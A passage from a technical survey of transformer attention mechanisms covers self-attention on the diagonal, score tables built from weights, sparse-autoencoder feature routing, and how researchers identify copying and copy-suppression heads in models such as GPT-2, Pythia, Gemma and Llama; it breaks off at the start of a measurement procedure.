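*Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) aimed to build an encoder that represents each word purely from its context, so the model had to hide every word from itself. Blocking the diagonal was not enough in a network with several layers, because the residual connection still passed the word along. The researchers had to fix the keys and values in every layer to the original word and position vectors and let only the queries change.

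Sha, Song and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on small six-layer causal transformers in *Bird-Eye Transformers for Text Generation Models*. In one version, they blocked every diagonal entry except the first token's. In two others, they multiplied each token's score for itself by 0.2 or by 2 before the softmax. The table gives perplexity on two collections of Wikipedia articles and bits per character on a third dataset, Enwiki8. Lower is better for both measures.

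| Diagonal | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | Enwiki8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.53 | 24.27 | 1.164 |
| Self-scores times 0.2 | 54.22 | 24.18 | 1.158 |
| Self-scores times 2 | 56.73 | 25.86 | 1.187 |
| Blocked | 54.08 | 24.05 | 1.155 |

Blocking the diagonal improved all three results by a little under 1%. The German-to-English translation score rose by 0.16 points from about 35, and the English-to-German score rose by 0.12 from about 28. Like Shi and colleagues, the researchers argue that the residual connection makes diagonal attention redundant. But the blocked model also gives more attention to earlier tokens, and that alone could explain the gains.

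Doubling the self-scores did more harm than blocking them did good. This is less surprising given how much doubling can change a head's attention. If a token's score for itself is 4 and a hundred other tokens score 0, doubling the self-score raises the token's share of attention from 35% to 97%, leaving the head with almost no context. Doubling also doesn't always strengthen the diagonal, because it lowers the token's share when the self-score is negative.

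In both blocking experiments, models trained without diagonal attention did no measurably worse. For the encoder, this is consistent with the norm-based results, in which the self part was already tiny. The evidence for causal models is weaker because it comes from models with vectors of only 300 to 512 numbers. The model that Jamil and Kapadia trained with negative self-scores did worse than a standard one, but their design also restricted how different tokens can match each other.

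### Removing it from a trained model

A model trained with a component may rely on it, even if the model can learn to do without it. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning robotics contest entry, describes adding XSA to a pretrained robot-control model. The loss at first got much worse, then recovered surprisingly fast with further training. The pretrained model evidently relied on the component along each token's own value that XSA removes, but the rest of the network could soon compensate for its removal. The author did no proper comparison with and without XSA, so it is unclear whether XSA made the final model better, worse or no different.

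That breakdown also can't be attributed to the diagonal alone, since XSA removes part of the context too. In the RoBERTa experiment with fixed attention matrices, keeping only the diagonal did no better than removing attention altogether. Without the context, then, the self parts of RoBERTa's heads, even at full strength, added nothing useful to what the residual connection and the feed-forward blocks supplied. But the experiment made every head attend fully to its own position, including heads whose OV circuits normally read other tokens, so it is weak evidence about the few heads that learned to attend to their own position in training.

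## When a feature attends to itself

How much a position attends to itself depends on the rest of the text, but a head computes its attention scores with fixed weights. We can use those weights to measure, without a text, how strongly the head matches a token, or a concept, with another copy of itself. The strength of this match can differ a lot from the head's diagonal attention mass.

### Scores between tokens

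Let E be the embedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Row a, written e_a, is the vector with which token a enters the network. The scores between all pairs of tokens form the table

T = E W_QK Eᵀ

with entries T_ab = e_aᵀ W_QK e_b, the score that token a gives to token b (leaving out normalization and the division by √d). The diagonal entry T_aa has the same form as a position's score for itself, but it applies to every visible copy of the token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each head has a table of about 2.5 billion scores.

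Suppose a head gives identical tokens a score of 10 and different tokens a score of 0. On the text "a b a", position 2 attends almost entirely to itself, but position 3 splits its attention between the two copies of "a", at positions 1 and 3. Its entry on the diagonal of the attention matrix is therefore only 0.5, although the head still scores the token's match with itself at 10. With m visible copies, the entry would be at most 1/m. On a text that repeats one word a hundred times, the head's diagonal attention mass is 0.05, the same as that of a head that attends equally to every visible position.

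By contrast, in the slash heads that Cheng and colleagues describe, queries and keys are nearly the same for every token, so the entries of T hardly differ. Such a head can still attend to the current position, because RoPE favours distance zero.

T is a complete description only if position plays no part in the score. GPT-2 adds a position vector p_i to each token vector, which splits the score in the first layer into four terms:

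e_aᵀ W_QK e_b + e_aᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_b + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

T contains only the first. In later layers the vectors also carry context, so E is no longer what the head reads.

### Heads that seek copies and a head that avoids them

Heads 1, 5 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) are duplicate-token heads. To find earlier copies of a token, they have to score identical tokens above different ones, so T must have a strong diagonal. Position then determines how they divide their attention among the copies. Head 5 has almost no positional preference, while heads 1 and 10 favour nearby copies. If a head's preference halved every 50 tokens, the current token would get two thirds of the attention and a copy 50 tokens back would get one third. Without a positional preference, each would get half.

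By contrast, head 5 in the next layer, known as L1H5, attends from a word to related words, but not to the word itself or its other occurrences. It attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "Monday" to other days of the week. For "red", the ten highest-scoring tokens include "Green", "blue" and "Yellow" but no version of "red". When a text contains no related word, the head attends to the marker at the start.

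This head depends almost entirely on the tokens themselves. Replacing the position vectors or the output of the first attention layer with averages barely changes its behaviour. The first feed-forward block matters, so the right input for T is each token's embedding plus that block's output for it. In the resulting table, scores are high within a group of related words but low on the diagonal. On average, the score peaks when two tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

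The explanation lies in the symmetric part of W_QK, the only part that affects a token's score for itself. This part has eigenvectors p_k with eigenvalues λ_k, and the self-score is

λ_1 (p_1 · x)² + λ_2 (p_2 · x)² + …

A square is never negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can lower the sum. In L1H5, 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative.

A toy version has two directions, one shared by all animals and one that separates cats from dogs, with eigenvalues of 4 and −4. If "cat" is (1, 0.5) and "dog" is (1, −0.5), the score of "cat" is 4 − 1 = 3 for itself and 4 + 1 = 5 for "dog". In the text "cat dog cat", 79% of the last word's attention goes to "dog" and 11% to each "cat".

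Setting the negative eigenvalue to zero makes "cat" score 4 for both itself and "dog". Multiplying the eigenvalue by −0.5 instead changes it to 2, so "cat" scores 4.5 for itself and 3.5 for "dog". The same changes to the real head's negative eigenvalues strengthen the diagonal of its score table while keeping the groups of related words intact. This is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues cause the avoidance, at least in the score table, but it doesn't show how the avoidance affects the model's predictions.

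### Learning to avoid the current token

A much simpler model developed the same kind of avoidance in training. In the January 2026 blog post *Sparse attention 2*, Ziming Liu trained a model with a single attention layer, no feed-forward block and no position embeddings. Its task was to read two tokens and output the first. Without position embeddings, the model seems to have no way to tell which token came first.

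At first, the perplexity stuck at about half the vocabulary size while the token vectors, which had only two dimensions, spread out along a line. Then they moved apart in the second dimension and formed a circle, and the model solved the task. Ziming Liu reports the learned query and key matrices for one run. Multiplying them gives W_QK:

| | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| First dimension | −196 | 1 |
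| Second dimension | 1 | −218 |

This matrix is almost a negative multiple of the identity. Because all the token vectors have about the same length, the negative sign makes each token's attention score for itself its lowest. The model attends to the previous token by suppressing attention to the current one, a strategy Ziming Liu calls "unattention".

The trick stops working on longer texts. With four tokens, the model can exclude the current one but cannot identify which of the other three came just before it. A head therefore needs information about position to attend to the previous token, but not to avoid attending to its own.

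### From tokens to features

A vector in the middle of a network contains much more than the identity of one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates such a vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. The approximation is z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … plus a constant, where d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given position.

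Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, use these directions to study attention without running the model on a text. They take SAEs trained on the residual stream at the end of each layer and compute scores for every head in the layer after it:

1. Take the direction d_i of every feature and normalize it as the next layer normalizes its input.
2. Multiply it by the head's query and key matrices, which gives each feature a query q_i and a key k_i.
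3. Compute s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d for all pairs of features, where d is the length of a query or key.
4. Apply the softmax to each row, so that the row for feature i becomes a set of shares a_ij that sum to 1.

The share a_ij simulates how much attention feature i would give to feature j if all the features in the dictionary competed for its attention. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 268 million such pairs per head. The diagonal entry a_ii measures how strongly feature i routes to itself.

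A head with a high a_ii can still move information between positions. Suppose one feature stands for "animal" and is active on both "cat" and "dog". If a head gives this feature a high score for attending to itself, "cat" attends to "dog", as in the toy version of L1H5.

Nor does a position's attention to itself depend only on the scores s_ii. Liu and Deng show that, leaving normalization aside, the score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features plus some terms that come from the SAE's added constant. When a position attends to itself, the sum is

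(sum over i of z_i² s_ii) + (sum over i ≠ j of z_i z_j s_ij)

With 50 active features, 50 terms pair a feature with itself and 2,450 pair it with a different feature. A token can attend strongly to itself even if none of its features does, as long as its features match one another.

### Query specialists and key hubs

Liu and Deng count two types of feature rather than reporting the average of a_ii. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares add up to more than 95%. It is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% on average. The table shows the percentage of features that qualify, averaged over all layers.

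| Model | Features per SAE | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Counting query specialists or key hubs doesn't isolate the features that route to themselves. A feature that gives all its attention to itself is a query specialist, but so is one that gives all its attention to another feature. With ten features, one that receives 100% from itself and nothing from the rest averages only 10%, so it can't be a key hub.

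Plots for all three models show the counts with and without self-attention. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Liu and Deng note from the Gemma-2-9B plot that excluding a feature's attention to itself lowers the number of query specialists, though many remain, and that the effect shrinks in later layers. They suggest that features shift from processing their own concepts to taking in information from other features. A later version keeps the plots but omits this comment.

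This is the closest their results come to a depth profile of the feature diagonal, and it is hard to interpret. If they left a_ii out of the sum, a feature with 6% of its attention on itself would fail the 95% threshold, and so would one with 100%. The gap between the two counts could therefore shrink with depth even if the average of a_ii did not. Publishing the distribution of a_ii for each layer would show how it changes with depth, and would require only the matrices that the method already produces.

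Overall participation in attention seems strongest in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the shares of query specialists and key hubs both roughly follow an inverted U with depth. More than 90% of features in some layers are query specialists in at least one head, but hardly any feature passes the threshold on average across a layer's heads, so each feature specializes in only a few of them. The share of key hubs reaches at most about 15%, with pronounced peaks in layers 3–10 and 26–32. The other two models show similar patterns over fewer layers.

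Liu and Deng also plot the raw scores s_ij, averaged over all keys and summed over heads. In Gemma-2-9B, the total is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama, it is negative almost everywhere and largest in magnitude in the middle layers. These curves are weaker evidence than the counts. As Liu and Deng note when they explain Llama's negative scores, adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. It does change the row's average, so the average doesn't show where attention goes in either model.

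Features with a clear meaning show the opposite depth profile in Gemma. About a quarter of Gemma's features promote a coherent group of output tokens, and these are most common in early and late layers. They tend to have slightly lower attention scores than other features, although the two groups' scores overlap widely. In the early layers of Llama, by contrast, features that respond to particular input tokens have higher attention scores than the rest.

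### Why Llama has fewer specialists

Llama's larger dictionary, which Liu and Deng suggest makes the competition for attention harder, can explain only a small part of the gap. Doubling the number of competing features roughly doubles the attention that goes to features outside the top ten. Correcting for this would be like lowering the threshold from 95% to 90.5%, and even at 90% Llama has only 11.7% query specialists.

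Second, they suggest that a larger dictionary splits one concept into several features, each with a weaker score. In their derivation, a direction x splits into two shorter copies, αx and (1 − α)x, so the query of each shrinks in proportion. But the derivation leaves out normalization, which gives both copies the same length as x and restores the original query. Splitting would weaken the scores only if the new features pointed in different directions, which is plausible but which nobody has measured here.

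Llama's low share is more surprising given that it has 32 heads per layer, compared with 16 in Gemma-2-9B and 8 in Gemma-2-2B, so each of its features has more chances to qualify in at least one head.

### What happens when a feature is removed

To test whether the weight-based scores predict anything in a running model, Liu and Deng removed features one at a time from the residual stream and measured the effect on the head where each feature scored highest. They drew 100 query specialists from each sampled layer. For each one, they ran the model on a text that strongly activates it, cut off at the token where its activation peaks. They compared each specialist with a feature that was active at the same token, had a direction of nearly the same length, and was neither a query specialist nor a key hub in any head. For key hubs, they kept the rest of the text and measured the attention from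 later tokens to the token with the feature.

The table gives the range of median effects across layers. For query specialists, the effect is the KL divergence between the attention shares before and after, which measures how much the distribution changed. For key hubs, it is the change in the average share of attention received.

| Test | Model | Flagged features | Comparison features | Flagged feature has larger effect |
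|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | Gemma-2-9B | 0.010–0.246 | 0.00004–0.0003 | 98–100% of pairs |
| Query specialists | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012–0.181 | 0.0002–0.0017 | 93–100% |
| Key hubs | Gemma-2-9B | 0.0008–0.0025 | 0.00003–0.0002 | 90–98% |
| Key hubs | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0001–0.0029 | 0.00001–0.0002 | 88–97% |

If a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens and then shifts to 65% and 35%, the KL divergence is roughly 0.05. Removing one query specialist can thus visibly affect a head. The effects for key hubs are much smaller, partly because they are averages over dozens of later tokens, and the hub is irrelevant to many of those tokens.

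The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The size of what a feature adds to the residual stream depends on both the length of its direction and its activation, but the pairs are matched only on the length of the direction. The specialist is at its peak activation on a text chosen for it, while the comparison feature only has to be active. Some of the gap may therefore come from removing a larger vector.

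These tests also don't show where the attention goes, because Liu and Deng report only the change in the whole row. The measurements for query specialists include the token's attention to itself, so the same runs could show whether removing a feature with a high a_ii reduces that attention.

### Features in a dictionary and features in a text

In a real text, softmax divides attention among tokens, each of which contains many features. The simulated softmax divides it among single features, including thousands that may be absent from the text. It also gives a feature that occurs once in a million tokens the same weight as a very common one.

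This makes the simulated competition stricter in one respect. If all other scores are equal, a feature in a dictionary of 16,384 needs a lead of about 12.6 to give itself 95% of its attention, while a token that competes with 255 others needs only 8.5.

Normalizing each feature on its own has the opposite effect. In a text, a feature is one component of a vector that the layer normalizes as a whole. If it makes up 30% of that vector's length at two positions, its match with itself contributes only 9% of its score in isolation, because the 30% enters once through the query and once through the key. A lead of 12.6 would shrink to about 1.1. Liu and Deng found that the ranking of features in Gemma-2-9B stays much the same with and without the separate normalization, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98. That supports comparing features, but not using a_ij to estimate attention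 in a text.

Both model families use RoPE, but the formula for s_ij contains no rotation, so it gives the score for two features at the same position. This helps when studying how a position attends to itself, but it makes the method less reliable for the lookups between positions that query specialists are supposed to perform.

How much a single s_ii matters depends on how many pairs of features contribute to a typical attention score. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes a first look at this in a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. A crosscoder is like an SAE but describes several layers with one set of features. The researchers subtracted the average activation at each position so that the features describe only what is specific to a text. They then split the attention score into parts that come from the averages alone, the features alone,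 or the two together.

The part that comes from interactions between specific features again consists of pairs. The researchers call these interactions "quite sparse". In their example, which covers the features active at two positions in one text, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other. If this is typical, a few pairs determine most scores, and a feature's match with itself could be one of them. But this example is the study's only evidence for attention, and its systematic measurements cover feed-forward blocks.

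In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that use only the current position. They trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate one layer of an 18-layer transformer, letting each feature move between positions by a weighted mixture of the layer's own attention patterns. When the network had to reproduce the residual stream after the whole layer, many features attended only to the current token, which suggests that they imitate the feed-forward block. When it had to reproduce only the output of the attention heads, far fewer did, but some remained. The researchers conclude that attention heads do some purely local computation.

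Jermyn and colleagues also propose "QK diagonalization", which learns one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys, then lets each query feature interact only with the key feature at the same index. The paired features can represent entirely different things, such as a question and its answer, so the method is unrelated to a feature attending to itself.

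## How copying heads are identified

The table T in the previous section shows where a head attends, using only its query and key weights. A similar table for the value and output weights shows what the head writes once it attends. Researchers use this second table to look for copying heads without running the model on text. They also decode a head's output on real text, or change part of its computation and measure the effect on the model's prediction.

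### The eigenvalue score

Let U be the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that turns a vector into a prediction score for every token. It has one row per token. A head that attends entirely to token a reads e_a and writes W_OV e_a, which changes the prediction scores by U W_OV e_a. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives the table

M = U W_OV Eᵀ

Column a of M lists how much each token's prediction score changes when the head attends to token a, and the diagonal entry M_aa is the change to a's own score. In row-vector notation, the same table is W_E W_OV W_U, the product of the embedding, OV circuit and unembedding matrices.

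Elhage and colleagues reduce this table to its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens, such as plural nouns, raise one another's scores. The copying score is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …) / (|λ_1| + |λ_2| + …)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for random weights, whose positive and negative eigenvalues balance. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so one can add up just the real parts, as *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* does. The calculation takes little compute even though M is large, because a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and these can be computed from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V Eᵀ U W_O instead.

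By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues are clearly copying heads. They call the score strong evidence rather than proof, and an example with a two-word vocabulary can show why.

| Head | Attends to "cat" | Attends to "dog" | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | cat +2, dog +1 | cat +1, dog +2 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Suppresses | cat −2, dog −1 | cat −1, dog −2 | −3, −1 | −1 |
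| Swaps | cat 0, dog +1 | cat +1, dog 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Always promotes "dog" | cat −1, dog +3 | cat −2, dog +4 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Raises both equally | cat +1, dog +1 | cat +1, dog +1 | 2, 0 | 1 |

The fourth head gets a perfect score although it promotes "dog" whatever it attends to, and lowers "cat" even when it attends to "cat". The last head also gets a perfect score but changes no probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the softmax. Subtracting each column's average from its entries reveals that the last head has no effect, since its table becomes all zeros, but the fourth head still scores 1.

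A few tokens can also dominate the result, because the eigenvalues of M have the same sum as its diagonal entries. If a head raises one token by 10 when it attends to it, lowers each of three others by 1 when it attends to them, and has no effects across tokens, its score is (10 − 3) / (10 + 3), or 0.54, even though it suppresses three of the four tokens. Counting the tokens with a positive M_aa, or those whose own score rises more than any other token's, guards against this.

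Even a reliable score describes only the direct path from one token's embedding to the prediction. Like T, it is less accurate for heads beyond the first layer, and later layers can transform what a head writes. The definition of copying is also somewhat loose. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This is copying in a meaningful sense, even if the heads don't promote any single word.

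### Decoding the output

The output test uses real text. At a given position, it finds the token the head attends to most, multiplies the head's output by U, and checks where that token ranks among all the prediction scores. A token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary ranks in the top ten about 0.02% of the time, so a head that regularly puts the attended token there is almost certainly promoting it.

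Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, checked both the attention and the output of heads in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models wrongly favour the repeated name, "John". In each of three models, they took the five heads that most favoured the repeated name and checked whether each head attended to that name and whether its OV circuit used the name's vector to raise the same name's prediction score. Fourteen of the fifteen heads met both conditions.

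Unlike the eigenvalue score, the output test includes the context in the attended vector. But it can miss a head that copies this context instead of the attended token. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text is about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head has written Zambia-related features into the position of "a". A head that copied those features would promote words about Zambia and fail a test that measures only whether it promotes "a".

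To catch such cases, Luger and colleagues split a head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one in the output. They studied a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. Its OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token in every example they examined, although the text and the reason for attending varied.

The output test doesn't show that the model uses what the head writes. Later layers may cancel that output, and a head whose output looks unrelated to the attended token may still help a later layer promote that token.

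### Scores for induction heads

An induction head has to attend to the right token and also copy it, so researchers give it two scores. They run the model on a random sequence of tokens that repeats, such as

7 3 9 1 7 3 9 1

where each number stands for an arbitrary token. At the second 3, an induction head should attend to the first 9 and promote 9 as the next token. The prefix-matching score is the average attention to tokens chosen in this way, and the copying score measures how much the head raises the attended token's prediction score relative to the others. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually follow one another.

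In the sequence A B … A, an induction head attends to B. The blog post *some common confusion about induction heads* describes prefix matching as attention to the first A, which is what a duplicate-token head does.

The prefix-matching score limits how much attention can fall on the diagonal. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the predicted tokens has at most 10% left for the current token at those positions. The limit applies only to repeated sequences, because most positions in ordinary text may have no match.

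A high prefix-matching score isn't enough to identify a copying head. Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend to the same tokens as induction heads but lower those tokens' logits, so a second score is needed to measure copying.

Random tokens are also unlike anything the model normally reads. For their visualization tool HeadVis, Luger and colleagues therefore compute an induction score on ordinary text, averaging a head's attention over the pairs of positions that exactly fit the pattern A B … A. This score measures only attention. It also misses heads that match more loosely, such as the rhyme-matching head from the "gleam" poem and heads that match words across languages or "aunt" with "uncle". The rhyme-matching head still copies what it attends to, so an exact-match score can miss a copying head.

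A high score also doesn't show that a head matters for a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that removing induction heads from Pythia 6.9B lowered accuracy on tasks with worked examples in the prompt little more than removing random heads did. Removing heads that carry a compact representation of the task lowered accuracy far more. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, however, Crosbie and Shutova report that removing even a few induction heads from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. Abstract patterns probably depend more on exact matching, but Crosbie and Shutova also report substantial harm on ordinary language tasks, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

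### Patching and its confounds

Researchers often use patching to test whether a head affects a prediction. They run the model on a target prompt and a donor prompt, then rerun the target prompt with the head's output replaced by its output from the donor run. If the prediction changes, the head's output matters for that prompt.

Patching doesn't show why a prediction changes, because it both removes the original output and inserts a new one, and either could cause the change. Dahiya and Blondin demonstrate this by patching whole positions in an early copy of Pythia 160M. When they replaced the vectors at the second "John" with those from a prompt that had another name there, the correct name's prediction score rose by 0.95 relative to the repeated name's. Random vectors of the same length produced a gain of 0.92, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the original vectors.

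To test individual heads, researchers first selected 12 to 22 heads per model whose replacement improved the prediction, and kept this selection fixed. To avoid introducing donor names, they then replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over separate prompts in which neither name occurred twice. This raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.18 to 0.80, so the heads had been favouring the wrong, repeated name.

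Dahiya and Blondin also compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for attention to the names, output size and similar properties. In the official Pythia 160M, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09 on the test prompts, far above the best matched set's 0.06. In a second 160M model, which they trained separately, the selected heads' effect was 0.319, only slightly above the best matched set's 0.316.

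Patching or removing one head at a time can also miss copying that many heads share. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied small models that copy the last number of a worked solution as their answer, even when someone inserted a wrong number there. Removing heads one by one pointed to a concentrated set of heads in Llama 3.2 1B but a widely distributed set in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The two models behave similarly, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal which heads copy.

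### Replacing only the value at the source

A head might favour the repeated name by detecting that some name occurs twice, without carrying the name itself. To distinguish this from copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only what the selected heads read at the first "John".

If j is the position of that name and i is the final position, the name's contribution to a head's output is A_ij W_O v_j, where v_j is the value vector. The researchers replaced v_j with the value vector from a donor prompt that had a different name at j but the same name as the target prompt at the second mention. They left the target prompt's tokens unchanged. A head that copies the name at j should then promote the donor prompt's name from that position.

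The table shows the average change in each name's prediction score at the early stage of training when the model most often chose the wrong name.

| Model | Heads changed | Repeated name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

In every model, the heads' support moved from the old name to the new one. The odds of the new name over the old rose about 70-fold in the official 160M model and roughly doubled in the 1B model. This is better evidence of copying than the other tests give, because changing the name at the source shifted the prediction toward that same name.

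This evidence is about a set of heads, and some of them may not copy at all. Every later position reads the same value vector, so part of the effect may also reach the prediction through positions other than the last. The heads' role also changed during training. By the end, replacing their outputs no longer consistently helped, and in the official 160M model the same set eventually became useful.

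Dahiya and Blondin also show why decoding needs a causal check. In the residual stream at a name's second mention, they found a direction that indicates whether the name has occurred before. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more of this direction, whereas it should have risen if the direction caused the wrong answers. Subtracting random directions had little effect.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether a self-routing head copies the current token. They would replace the head's value vector at that position with one from a different token, keep the attention shares fixed, and check whether the prediction shifts towards the replacement token. No published experiment appears to do this.

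### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head L10H7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from 0). After "All's fair in love and", early parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the prediction score for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". A copying head could have the same attention pattern in this sentence, so L10H7's attention would be easy to mistake for copying.

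L10H7 is a suppressor by both the weight test and the output test. McDougall and colleagues computed M after replacing each token's embedding with the first feed-forward block's output for that token, which is closer to what a later head receives as input. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own entry is among the ten lowest in its column. They also examined cases in web text where the head attended strongly to a token. In 78.2% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most.

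L10H7's QK circuit directs attention to the token that the model is about to predict. When the query represents the predicted token, 95.7% of tokens match themselves better than any other token. The match is much weaker when the query represents the current token, so L10H7 is not simply a duplicate-token head. It should attend strongly to its own position only when the model predicts that the current token will repeat immediately.

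To estimate how much of the head this account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept only what it reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts. From each of those contributions, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head) / (divergence without the head's direct effect)

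Copy suppression alone preserves 76.9% of the head's direct effect, measured by KL divergence. For example, if removing the direct effect changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.100, keeping only copy suppression would leave a divergence of about 0.023. Restricting only the tokens the head reads preserves 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserves 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part comes from what the head writes besides lowering the prediction of the attended token.

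This percentage measures the head's effect on predictions, not the fraction of texts where it suppresses a word. It doesn't explain when or how strongly the head activates. The account fits best in the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the prediction most, with 88.1% explained.

Because of such heads, a test that removes a copying head can understate how much that head contributed. In a version of the task with repeated names, McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the correct name. This left L10H7 and another suppressor with less to suppress, so the correct name's score fell less than it otherwise would have. These two suppressors accounted for 39% of the compensation by later parts of the model.

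Copy suppression also seems to explain the heads that attend like induction heads but lower the model's prediction of the attended token. In several model families, the heads that did this most strongly on repeated random text tended to be the ones that suppressed names. McDougall and colleagues also found suppressors in Llama 2, but they were weaker.

### Diagonal mass against copying

A head's QK and OV circuits are separate, so a head with high or low diagonal mass can either copy or suppress tokens. No study appears to report both diagonal attention mass and a copying test for the same head, and the examples in the table rely on partial measurements.

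Head L8H9 of the fully trained Pythia 160M is an example of suppression with low diagonal mass. In Dahiya and Blondin's experiments, the final token puts 93.4% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name, which leaves at most 6.6% for itself. The evidence for suppression with high diagonal mass comes from self-attending heads that Elhage and colleagues suggest may delete information. The negative eigenvalues of these heads' W_OV matrices show that the heads remove some of what they read, but not that they make the model less likely to predict the current word.

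The cell for heads that attend to the current token and copy it is empty. Such heads may be rare near the end of a network, because promoting the current token there means predicting that it will appear twice in a row. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so any part of a token's embedding left in the residual stream already makes the model more likely to repeat that token. A self-routing head that copies would add to this effect, which a suppressing head would counteract. In earlier layers, a head could strengthen the current token's vector for later layers to use without making the model repeat the token.

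| | Copies | Suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| High diagonal mass | No measured example | Heads of Elhage and colleagues that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative W_OV eigenvalues; diagonal mass not reported |
| Low diagonal mass | Induction heads of Elhage and colleagues, with positive OV eigenvalues and attention to earlier tokens; diagonal mass not reported | L8H9 in Pythia 160M, studied by Dahiya and Blondin; at most 6.6% of the final token's attention on itself |

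## Where copying heads sit across depth

In the models studied so far, the attention that copies a name into the answer acts mostly in the second half of the network. Heads that copy the meaning of a whole word are most common somewhat before the middle. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because one favours heads near the end of a network and another can't detect heads in the last layer.

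Layer numbers here start at 0, and relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of layers. The last layer of a 12-layer model therefore has a relative depth of 11/12, or 0.92.

### Names in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, solves the repeated-name task from the previous section, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the repeated name. They found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for solving it. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and mark the name as repeated. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) move this information to the final position, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and raise its prediction score.

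The name movers are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 (relative depth 0.75) and head 0 in layer 10 (relative depth 0.83). Head 7 in layer 10 and one head in layer 11 are suppressors.

The heads that prepare the answer must come earlier, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written. GPT-2 small has duplicate-token heads as early as layer 0. An induction head that influences the layer 9 name movers through an S-inhibition head must be in layer 7 or earlier, a relative depth of at most 0.58. These induction heads also copy, but in this task the model uses their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat.

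The test that identified the name movers favours late heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure only a head's direct effect on the prediction, which excludes any effect that passes through other heads. If a head in layer 3 copied "Mary" into the residual stream and a head in layer 9 then read it, the layer 3 head would have no direct effect, however much the answer depended on it.

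"Interpretability in the Wild" also checked what the name movers write, by applying each head's OV circuit to the vectors of names after the first feed-forward block. The name itself was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This check doesn't require a direct path from the head to the prediction, so running it on every layer could show whether earlier heads also copy names. A complete list of the heads that copy names in the intact model would still leave out GPT-2 small's backup heads, which copy the name only when someone disables the regular name movers.

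### Single tokens and whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for two kinds of copying head. One kind copies the next token, as an ordinary induction head does. The other copies a whole word or name that consists of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". To find the second kind, they measured each head as follows:

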